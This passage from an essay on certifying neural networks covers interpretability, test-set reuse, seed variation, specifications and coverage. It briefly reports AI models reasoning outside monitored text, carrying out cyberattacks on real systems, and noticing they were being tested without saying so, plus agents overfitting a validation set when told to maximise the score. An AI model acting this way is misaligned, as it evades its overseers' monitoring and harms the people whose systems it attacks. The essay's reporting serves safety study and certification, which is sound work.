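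Two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand a network's mechanisms fully. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could work on directly, with measurable progress. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, where full understanding had long been the team's aim. The Anthropic team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

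Much of Lindsey's argument is about urgency. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. The company also has incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems. These are good reasons to want interpretability, but they mostly call for finding and diagnosing faults rather than certifying that a model has none.

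Some researchers think the ambitious goal is closer than it looks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons, the individual intermediate values in a network's layers, have jobs that people can understand. In a preliminary audit of a language model with 32 billion weights, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of the units they examined had one main job and about 7% had two related ones, leaving 2–4% unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and he works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Even if he is right, a network with a million neurons would have 20,000 unexplained ones at the 2% rate. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also not enough to predict what they will do together.

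Tools for interpreting networks are already useful for finding problems. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal values in text, and a second to rebuild the values from that text. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding values close to the originals. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so in its output. Other methods supported the finding. But nothing in the training explicitly rewards a faithful explanation.

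Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to examine unlearning, which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A developer who looked only at the lower test scores could easily have missed this. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

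Interpretability methods can also produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. An inspector who receives an explanation should therefore ask whether the same method gives an equally good one for an untrained network.

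In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved that certain explanations hold. They studied circuits, small sets of components thought to produce a given behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers keep its components running, fix all the others at constant values, and check whether the output stays close to that of the full network, usually on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead joined the circuit and the full network into one larger network and used a verification program to check every input in a small region around the chosen images.

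| Images | Circuits found by sampling that held throughout the region | Average components, sampled and proved | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

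The proved circuits held in every case, by construction, and were only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit, but most of the circuits it found failed on inputs very close to the images used to find them. This is a serious reason to doubt explanations that researchers have checked only on examples. The proofs cover small regions and benchmark networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models.

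A proved circuit may not be the only correct explanation. One of Hadad and colleagues' toy networks has six components and two inputs, each 0 or 1, and always returns the second input. One component copies the second input, so it is a perfect circuit by itself. Another circuit uses two different components. One copies the first input and the other shows whether the two inputs differ, which together is enough to determine the second input. If the network was supposed to return the first input, both circuits would still correctly explain its output, even though that output would be wrong whenever the inputs differ.

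### Whether approval needs understanding at all

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue against demanding explanations from medical AI. In his view, a treatment is justified by careful evidence that it works, and a medical AI system should likewise have to be proven accurate for its intended use. A convincing explanation of how a treatment works can even mislead doctors. They once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a known warning of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

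The best reply to London is that some uses require failure rates too low for a trial like those used for drugs to confirm. A trial with a few thousand patients can reveal a harm that affects one in a hundred. Regulators accept that rarer harms may appear only after approval, when doctors can report them and a company can withdraw the drug. A trial of that size could not come close to confirming the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft. Conditions also change more for many networks than for most drugs. Next year's patients will have much the same bodies as this year's, but a camera network may have to handle new road layouts, lenses and kinds of vehicle.

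London's argument is therefore strong for an X-ray reader that has an error rate of a few per cent and whose results a radiologist checks, but much weaker for flight control. A certifier needs to understand the network, or to have something that can replace that understanding, where tests cannot provide enough evidence, but neither case makes understanding valuable for its own sake.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a stricter conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She would rather use a model that people can understand from the start than build a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. A simple model that always agreed with the opaque one would make the opaque one unnecessary. If it agrees 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user may not know which ones. One of her examples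 is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the formula secret, yet a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predict reoffending about as accurately.

Rudin denies that readable models must be less accurate, and she has good evidence for data like these. Readable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises pedestrians well. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that explain each answer by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, but ordinary network layers still calculate the similarity. If the most readable model available misses more pedestrians than an opaque one, requiring its use could lead to more deaths.

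Even so, her argument is useful to a certifier, who can start by asking whether a function needs a network at all. The autopilot's roll limit plainly doesn't need one.

### How far the second premise holds

The second premise, that nobody can reliably tell from a network's weights what it will do outside the tests, is false for some networks. The braking network is an exception because of its positive weights, and for other small networks a verification program can prove limits on the outputs over a stated range of inputs. For networks that interpret road scenes or produce language, the premise is well supported when it covers all the conditions they will meet in service. Interpretability tools can reveal faults in these networks, and such a fault is good grounds for refusing approval. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence for granting it, because nobody yet knows how many faults the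 tools miss.

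## What a good test score leaves open

Since nobody can tell from a driving network's weights how it will behave, developers rely heavily on its score on held-out examples. That score may be too high because the developer chose the network partly because it happened to do well on those examples. A fresh or larger test set corrects this. But networks with equal scores can behave quite differently on other kinds of input, and more examples from the same source won't reveal the difference.

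### Choosing the luckiest of a hundred networks

Suppose a developer trains 100 networks that all have a true accuracy of exactly 90%, though the developer doesn't know this, and scores each on the same 1,000 examples. A typical network gets about 900 right, give or take some luck. The standard error, which measures the usual size of that luck, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the best network will score around 90 + 2.5 × 0.95 ≈ 92.4%. It seems to make a quarter fewer errors than the others, but it is no better than they are. The calculation assumes that each network's luck is independent. Real networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same examples, so the inflation is usually smaller.

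On 1,000 fresh examples, the winner's expected score falls back to 90%. But if the developer trains another hundred networks and keeps the one that scores best on these examples, the new winner will again score about 92.4%, and the examples are no longer a fair test. A larger set reduces the problem even when the developer reuses it. With 100,000 examples, the standard error is 0.095 points and the best of 100 networks scores about 90.2%.

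A developer can inflate a test result much faster by combining information from many scores than by keeping only the best one. If 100 answer sheets are filled in at random for a test of 1,000 yes/no questions, the best sheet will score about 54%. The developer can then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and let all 100 sheets vote on each question. The sheets now average about 51.3%, and combining their small advantages raises the vote's score to about 60%. With 1,000 sheets, the best single sheet scores about 55%, but the vote scores about 79%. On new questions, the vote would be right half the time.

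Nobody builds a driving network this way, but a long tuning campaign is somewhat similar when each experiment responds to earlier scores on the same test set. The strong form of this worry is that much of the progress researchers report on old benchmarks isn't real.

### Rebuilding two heavily used test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this for two collections of photographs that researchers had been tuning networks on for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has small photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger ones of a thousand kinds. They collected new images from the same sources, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and copied the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. Then they ran existing networks on the new images.

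Every network did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. If tuning on the old images had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost much of their lead, because they came after the most tuning. Instead their lead grew. On CIFAR-10, the results lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

A network that scores 90% on the old images would score about 79.4% on the new ones, and one that scores 95% would score about 87.9%, so a 5-point lead would grow to about 8.5 points. The rankings hardly changed on either collection.

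Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. For ImageNet, they had recorded how many human labellers picked each photograph as an example of its class. When they chose new photographs that matched the original images on this measure, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they kept only the new photographs that most labellers had picked, it rose by 2.1 points. Both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

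This is good evidence against the strong form of the worry. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a milder form, in which tuning might have inflated every network's score by about the same amount. The rankings would still hold, which is enough for a researcher who wants to know which method is better. But a certifier needs the error rate itself, and in this experiment it changed by about 14 percentage points depending on which correctly labelled photographs the team kept.

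### Later experiments on tuning and reuse

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation directly by training 36,000 networks. They took eight architectures for each of five tasks and split the data afresh 30 times per architecture. For each split, they trained 30 networks with random hyperparameters, then picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The difference between their test scores is the gain from tuning on the test set.

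On CIFAR-10, the average gap was only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and it disappeared on the new images that Recht and colleagues collected. On a language task with 2,767 examples in total, the gap was between 1.3 and 2.8 points. When every architecture had the same advantage, the rankings stayed the same on three tasks, and on each of the other two, one pair of nearly equal architectures swapped places. But when only one architecture had the advantage, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases.

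A similar unfair comparison has happened on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several private versions and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high. An inspector should therefore ask how many versions a developer tried, as well as what the best one scored.

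Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which ignores earlier scores. AI agents respond to earlier scores, and Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied whether this leads them to exploit a validation set. Their agents could ask for validation scores but not see the examples. After an agent had found a good network, a second model summarised its strategy in a few words, and a fresh agent tried to rebuild the network from the summary and the training data. For one language model, 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to match the original performance. A summary this short cannot capture the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so the strategy was probably good in general.

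The agents behaved differently when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Of 102 saved versions, 38 did more than 10% better on the validation data than on data the agents had never seen. These gains vanished when a fresh agent rebuilt the networks from short summaries. An authority could use the same check on a developer, or keep the test examples secret and limit what each attempt reveals.

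Bertran and colleagues also tried the second approach, telling agents only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. These agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. The limited feedback also gives a mathematical guarantee. With 5,000 examples, up to 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the winner's score is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. That margin would be useful for an X-ray reader but is far too coarse for the failure rates in aviation.

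Safety tests usually have many criteria, such as detecting pedestrians at night or cyclists in rain, which may weaken the protection. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out that a candidate can be the best on some weighting of the criteria without being the best overall, so developers get more feedback to exploit. The number of test examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts when there is one criterion, but can grow with the square root when there are many. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 therefore doubles the number of examples needed with one criterion, but can multiply it by ten with many.

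Allouah and Duchi attacked four language model benchmarks, using a voting trick much like the one with the answer sheets. When they could see results for separate tasks, their entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When they could see only overall scores that set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and nobody knows how often ordinary development produces the same result.

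### Equal scores and different behaviour

Networks that get the same score on a perfectly fair test set, even one with a million examples, may not be interchangeable. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that a training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They call such a procedure underspecified.

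They illustrate this with the early weeks of an epidemic, when the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the number of people that each infected person infects per day, and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Suppose the data show a rate of 0.2. This fits β = 0.3 with D = 10, since 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. It also fits β = 0.7 with D = 2, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In the first case, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the epidemic, and in the second, less than 5%. Holding back some of the early data as a test set can't settle the matter, because both models predict them equally well. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would.

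A neural network has far more numbers for training to set, which leaves more room for this kind of ambiguity. To look for it, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already been trained on about 300 million other images. They tested both groups on standard test images, distorted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

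| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The distortions lowered every network's accuracy, as distribution shift usually does. Underspecification shows up in the standard deviations. The spread among the ResNet-50 copies was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on standard ones, so two copies with nearly identical standard scores could easily score 17% and 22% on pixelated images. The standard score was a poor predictor of which copies would do well on a distortion, and doing well on one distortion didn't reliably predict doing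 well on another. The copies stayed fairly close together on brightness, though, so training had determined some of their behaviour much more fully than the rest.

### Cameras, patients and seeds

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in networks meant for clinics. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from retinal photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. They performed almost alike on 3,712 photographs from familiar types of camera, but varied more on 287 photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. Small samples produce more variation by chance, but a statistical test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.7%. Two of the networks estimated risk about equally reliably for each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability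 clearly differed for the new type.

The evidence from D'Amour and colleagues' ten skin-disease networks is weaker. Accuracy on one skin type varied more between networks than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but they ran the same check on four skin types. The probability of getting at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance in four such checks is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. They rightly called this result exploratory.

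More recent work on retinopathy found much larger differences. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, researchers trained the same network with four seeds and compared its grades with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On photographs from the same collection as the training data, agreement averaged 0.882, with a standard deviation of 0.009. On a second collection, it averaged 0.410, with a standard deviation of 0.057. The best network caught 35% of the second collection's 457 cases serious enough for referral, and the worst caught 16%. None of the four was fit for use there, but a clinic that had seen only the first set of scores would not have known that, or how much the share of cases caught depended on the seed.

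Seeds can matter to individual patients even when the images come from a familiar source. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time may disagree about as many as 20% of patients, if they never fail on the same ones. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, with 50 seeds for each combination of images and architecture. In their main experiments, statistical tests distinguished only two networks from the best in their group. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with one architecture, to 50%, for breast ultrasound with another. This measure is strict, because one different answer among the 50 counts as disagreement, but the network that gave that answer could have been the one used for the patient.

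The effect isn't always this large. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports on four chest X-ray models retrained with three new seeds each. On a score that runs from 0 to 1, two of the models varied by 0.001 or less and the most sensitive by 0.014. All these tests used the same set of images, so they don't show what would happen at another hospital.

### Seeds in current speech and language models

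In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned (trained further on new data) a speech recogniser built on a language model with about 2 billion weights. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. The runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings of the kind used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The run with the lowest error rate on recordings like those used in training had the highest on Common Voice.

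A version of the model with four times as many weights showed the same pattern over three runs, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied also reduced the differences between seeds on most measures, but did not remove them.

Seeds also affect larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between three runs that differed only in their seeds than it did when the researchers changed the data or the training method, and they had to withdraw five conclusions they had already drafted. The share of questions on which the model never gave its answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Yet all three versions kept reasoning in Greek. As with brightness in the ImageNet networks, training produced this behaviour consistently, while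 accuracy and answer format varied with the seed.

Larger models may vary less from one random seed to another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models grew more alike again, while those of smaller models never did. But predictions remained less consistent for rare words than for common ones, and certifiers usually worry more about rare inputs.

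### Why more of the same data doesn't help

A larger test set makes each network's score more precise. In the example with 100 equal networks, it removes the luck that made one network look best. But the copies of ResNet-50 really differ on pixelated images, and testing them on a million more clear photographs would only confirm that they are equally good at clear ones.

Ginjala and colleagues checked this using the ratio of the error rate for the worst-served accent group to the rate for the best-served one. When they enlarged the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the statistical uncertainty of one run's result shrank by a factor of nine, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.273 to 1.219. The larger set included the accents on which the runs differed, so it could show their disagreement more clearly, but it could not reduce it.

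To find such differences before a network goes into use, developers need stress tests, with inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe several kinds. Developers can break down the results by group, such as skin type, or test under changed conditions, such as a new camera. They can also alter one input at a time and check whether the output changes as it should.

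*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used the last kind on six of that year's leading or widely used AI models. On medical questions with images from the journal JAMA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% and OpenAI's o3 scored 84.7%. When the researchers removed the images, Gemini fell to 74.9% but o3 only to 82.7%, so the two had apparently reached nearly the same score in different ways. In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different answer correct, and OpenAI's GPT-5 dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. Neither result could have been predicted from the original scores. Some of the new images may have been harder, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, and newer models may do better.

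Testing at new sites can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but it is still uncommon in some fields. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review of 69 studies, found that only 12 had tested their networks on data from other institutions. It also found that 58% reported using a fixed seed, which it recommends as a minimum standard. Fixing the seed lets other people repeat a run, but it doesn't show how different the result might have been with another seed. To show that, developers need to train several times with different seeds and report the spread. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, a study of brain tumour scans, found that changing the seed made as much difference as switching between the two systems it compared when the task was to outline the tumour core in scans from new sites.

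An aircraft carries one network with fixed weights, but the 49 unused networks still help show how far its test result can be trusted. The seed stops mattering once the developer has chosen a network, and the chosen one may be excellent. But if the other 49 would have passed the same test and some of them fail in fog, passing the test is poor evidence that the chosen one won't, so the manufacturer has to test that network in fog.

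Another option is to keep several networks and act only when they agree. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this improved accuracy on the cases where the networks agreed, while doctors would handle the rest. The method can't catch errors that all the networks share, and they found some of those too. It also needs someone or something to take over when the networks disagree.

Like any other test, a stress test becomes less reliable once developers use it to choose between networks. If a developer trains 50 networks and keeps the one that does best on pixelated images, that network's score on those images is probably too high. It may also be little better than the others on blurred images, because results on different distortions were only weakly correlated.

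### What seed studies add to the second premise

The second premise is about predicting a network's behaviour from its weights. D'Amour and colleagues had the weights of all 50 ResNet-50 copies, but they learned which ones could cope with pixelated images by running them. Their experiment undermines the reply that nobody needs to read the weights because the training method and a good score already determine the behaviour closely enough. It doesn't show that predicting the behaviour from the weights is impossible, because they didn't try to do so.

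The support is strongest for conditions missing from the training data, such as a new camera, and weaker for behaviour that stays the same across random seeds. For inputs that resemble the test set, a score on fresh examples is a good guide to average accuracy, and the premise is consistent with this. A developer can always add another condition to the tests, but someone first has to think of it and decide what the network should do in it.

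## Whether the intended behaviour can be written down

A manufacturer that tests its pedestrian detector in fog needs to know the right output for each foggy image. Usually a person looks at the image and marks the pedestrians. This works for one image at a time, but verification needs a specification that covers all the images the detector will receive, and nobody has managed to write one. The roll-hold network does have a specification, a written rule that gives the right output for every angle, including those nobody has tried.

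### Doses, distances and pedestrians

Suppose a network controls an infusion pump, and the patient must never receive more than 0.1 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight in any hour. The limit for a 70 kg patient is 7 mg, so if the patient has had 5 mg in the past hour, the network may order at most 2 mg now. A rule for air traffic can be just as clear. If two aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, then 4 miles and 1,200 feet is acceptable, but 4 miles and 800 feet is not. Each rule determines which outputs are dangerous for every possible input, though neither determines the best dose or route.

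The rule "Brake for any pedestrian less than 30 metres ahead" does not define a pedestrian in terms of the pixels the network receives. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸². As *CAMUS* (2019) points out, these are all technically images, but few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones. A definition such as "an upright shape with two legs" leaves out wheelchair users and people in long coats, and it includes statues. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) cites evidence that rules can only partly capture human categories like "pedestrian", and that people also need examples.

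Developers use neural networks for such tasks because the intended behaviour is hard to write down. Bollig remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, we probably wouldn't need a network. Some useful properties are still easy to formalise, for instance that a tiny change to an image shouldn't change its classification. But a detector could have that property and still miss a child in both the original image and the altered one.

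Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, would still be usable without a specification. They gave more weight to the strongly recommended methods.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
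| A specification, but people can't read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The pump network belongs in the bottom row. Reading its weights is of little use, but testers can use almost all the methods they would use on ordinary code. A pedestrian detector's weights are also of little use, and its intended behaviour can't be written down, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods apply to it. These figures depend on the two researchers' judgement about which methods apply.

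### No line of code for the requirement

An inspector of conventional software can follow a requirement down to the code that implements it and on to a test. In a pedestrian detector, each response depends on many weights, which also affect the responses to many other images. If the manufacturer drops the requirement to detect cyclists, an engineer can't single out the weights that implement it and delete them. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that developers therefore can't use traceability to show that they have implemented every requirement.

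The network still runs on ordinary code, which multiplies, adds and applies ReLU. Testers can measure how much of this code their tests run, but the result is nearly meaningless. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code for most of the networks they tested. The same code could run a good detector, a bad one or a network that recognises cats, and tests could cover all of it in each case. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), developers can meet the DO-178C objectives for structural coverage, but they need additional work to find unintended functions.

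If a programmer leaves in the autopilot a test mode that switches off the 30-degree limit, a reviewer may notice that the branch serves no requirement, or the coverage report may list it as code that no test has reached. The X-ray model that learned to respond to a letter in the corner of the image has no separate branch for this fault, because the weights that respond to the letter also help with the rest of the image, and every test uses them. To expose the fault, someone has to suspect it and try an X-ray with the letter removed.

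### Measuring coverage of neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron counts as covered once some test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. Inputs that each ran all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons, so neuron coverage can at least distinguish a large test set from a tiny one. Their program altered images both to raise neuron coverage and to make networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network from Nvidia correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version.

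It isn't clear that coverage helps these programs find errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that they probably find errors because they deliberately search for wrong answers. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, found that raising neuron coverage made test sets expose fewer defects, look less natural, and produce a more lopsided mix of answers. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust* (2022), researchers found several thousand errors by altering images and improved the detectors by retraining them, but found no evidence that the coverage measures helped.

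A newer measure, called NLC, uses the spread of the neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, show what can go wrong with a single neuron. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Add two more tests, with outputs of 5 and −5, and it drops to

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

Adding a test can lower the NLC score. NLC's inventors suggested ignoring any test that does so, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. For the values 5, −5, 10 and −10, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

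Ren, Song and colleagues (*Antidote or Placebo*, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The measures were better at recognising varied test sets, succeeding in 26 of 33 set-ups for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another. A low score may therefore usefully indicate that the tests are too alike, but a high score is poor evidence that they would find the errors.

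Tests can activate every neuron in a network and still miss errors that depend on combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron for noses and another for red. Ordinary faces and red cars activate both neurons, yet the network might still classify a clown with a red nose as a car. Gaps in coverage are also harder to use than they are in ordinary software. A programmer can read an uncovered line of code and work out which test would reach it, but doing the same for a neuron requires knowing what it does. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have functions people can understand, coverage could become more informative, though errors that depend on combinations would remain a problem.

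### Data in place of detailed requirements

EASA's 2024 concept paper puts much of the detail into requirements on the data. It keeps ordinary written requirements for the system as a whole. For the learned part, it also expects requirements on where the data come from, how people label them, how accurate they are and which conditions they cover. EASA accepts that some of these won't trace back to a higher-level requirement, and asks developers to have those considered in the safety assessment. It published a proposed update of the paper in June 2026.

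The labelling instructions are probably the closest thing a pedestrian detector has to a detailed specification. They define whether a cyclist, a face on a bus advertisement, or someone almost hidden behind a van counts as a pedestrian. An inspector can read them and notice omissions, such as wheelchair users. Each labelled image then works as a very small requirement, which specifies the correct output for that image.

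But a million such requirements cover only a million images. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set can't replace a specification, because a training set is always incomplete and may not be typical of the inputs in use, while a specification can cover infinitely many cases. The autopilot rule determines what to do at 31.7 degrees even if nobody has ever recorded that angle. People know what the output should be for a child in a dinosaur costume, but photographs of adults in ordinary clothes don't specify it.

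Researchers have tried several ways to specify behaviour beyond the labelled examples. The most common, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), is to define a small region around each training image and require the network to give the same answer for every image in it. These regions contain infinitely many images, but nearly all of them look just like photographs the developer already had.

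*CAMUS* uses a simulator instead. An engineer sets a pedestrian's position, the simulator draws the scene, and the car must brake for every setting that puts a pedestrian in its path. This defines "pedestrian" exactly, but only for pedestrians drawn by that simulator. *Generate and Verify* (2020) does something similar with a trained image generator, which may itself be inaccurate. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a second network as the specification. Whenever that network recognises a stop sign, the driving network must slow down. The researchers recommend training the two networks on different data. If both miss the same faded sign, the driving network meets the specification even though the car doesn't slow down.

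### Operational design domains and rare conditions

If nobody can define the right output for every image, a developer can at least limit the conditions in which the system will operate, known as the operational design domain (ODD). For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, the ODD might include daylight, at least 5 km of visibility, a paved runway and a distance of no more than 3 nautical miles. The term comes from the car industry, where it covers the whole driving system. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) explains that EASA uses it for the learned component alone and uses "operational domain" for the whole system. Werner (2025) complains in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* that EASA requires both but provides no format or method for defining them.

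Data for an ODD should be complete, with examples from every relevant part of it, and representative, with each condition about as common as it will be in service. It is hard to achieve both with one data set. Say that it snows during 0.5% of driving, and that a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in snow and 1% otherwise. A representative set of 10,000 images has only about 50 with snow. A developer who wants to study snow might make it half of the set, but the average miss rate would then be 15.5%, while the rate in service is

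0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 30% ≈ 1.1%.

The developer can correct for this only by knowing how often it snows. According to *Formulating an Engineering Framework*, an EASA-initiated research project called MLEAP had the same difficulty. To judge whether data are complete and representative, the project's researchers needed to know exactly how far certain phenomena extend and how they are distributed.

One method that EASA suggests for checking completeness is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the examples in each. Suppose a developer lists ten conditions, such as the weather, the time of day, the road surface and the pedestrian's clothing, and gives each one five possible values. The number of boxes is

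5¹⁰ = 9,765,625,

or about 9.8 million. A data set of a million images would leave at least 89% of them empty. Some boxes don't matter, because it doesn't snow at 35 °C. But an eleventh condition with five values would raise the total to about 49 million.

EASA asks developers to cover every pair of conditions when they evaluate a network's performance, which is more manageable than covering every combination of all the conditions. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. One test includes 45 of these, so a developer needs at least 25 tests, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. These tests would be a good way to find a detector that fails in low sun on wet roads. If the detector fails only when the pedestrian also wears a dark coat, they could easily miss it. There are 15,000 combinations of three values,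 and each test includes 120 of them, so 40 tests cover at most 4,800, or 32%.

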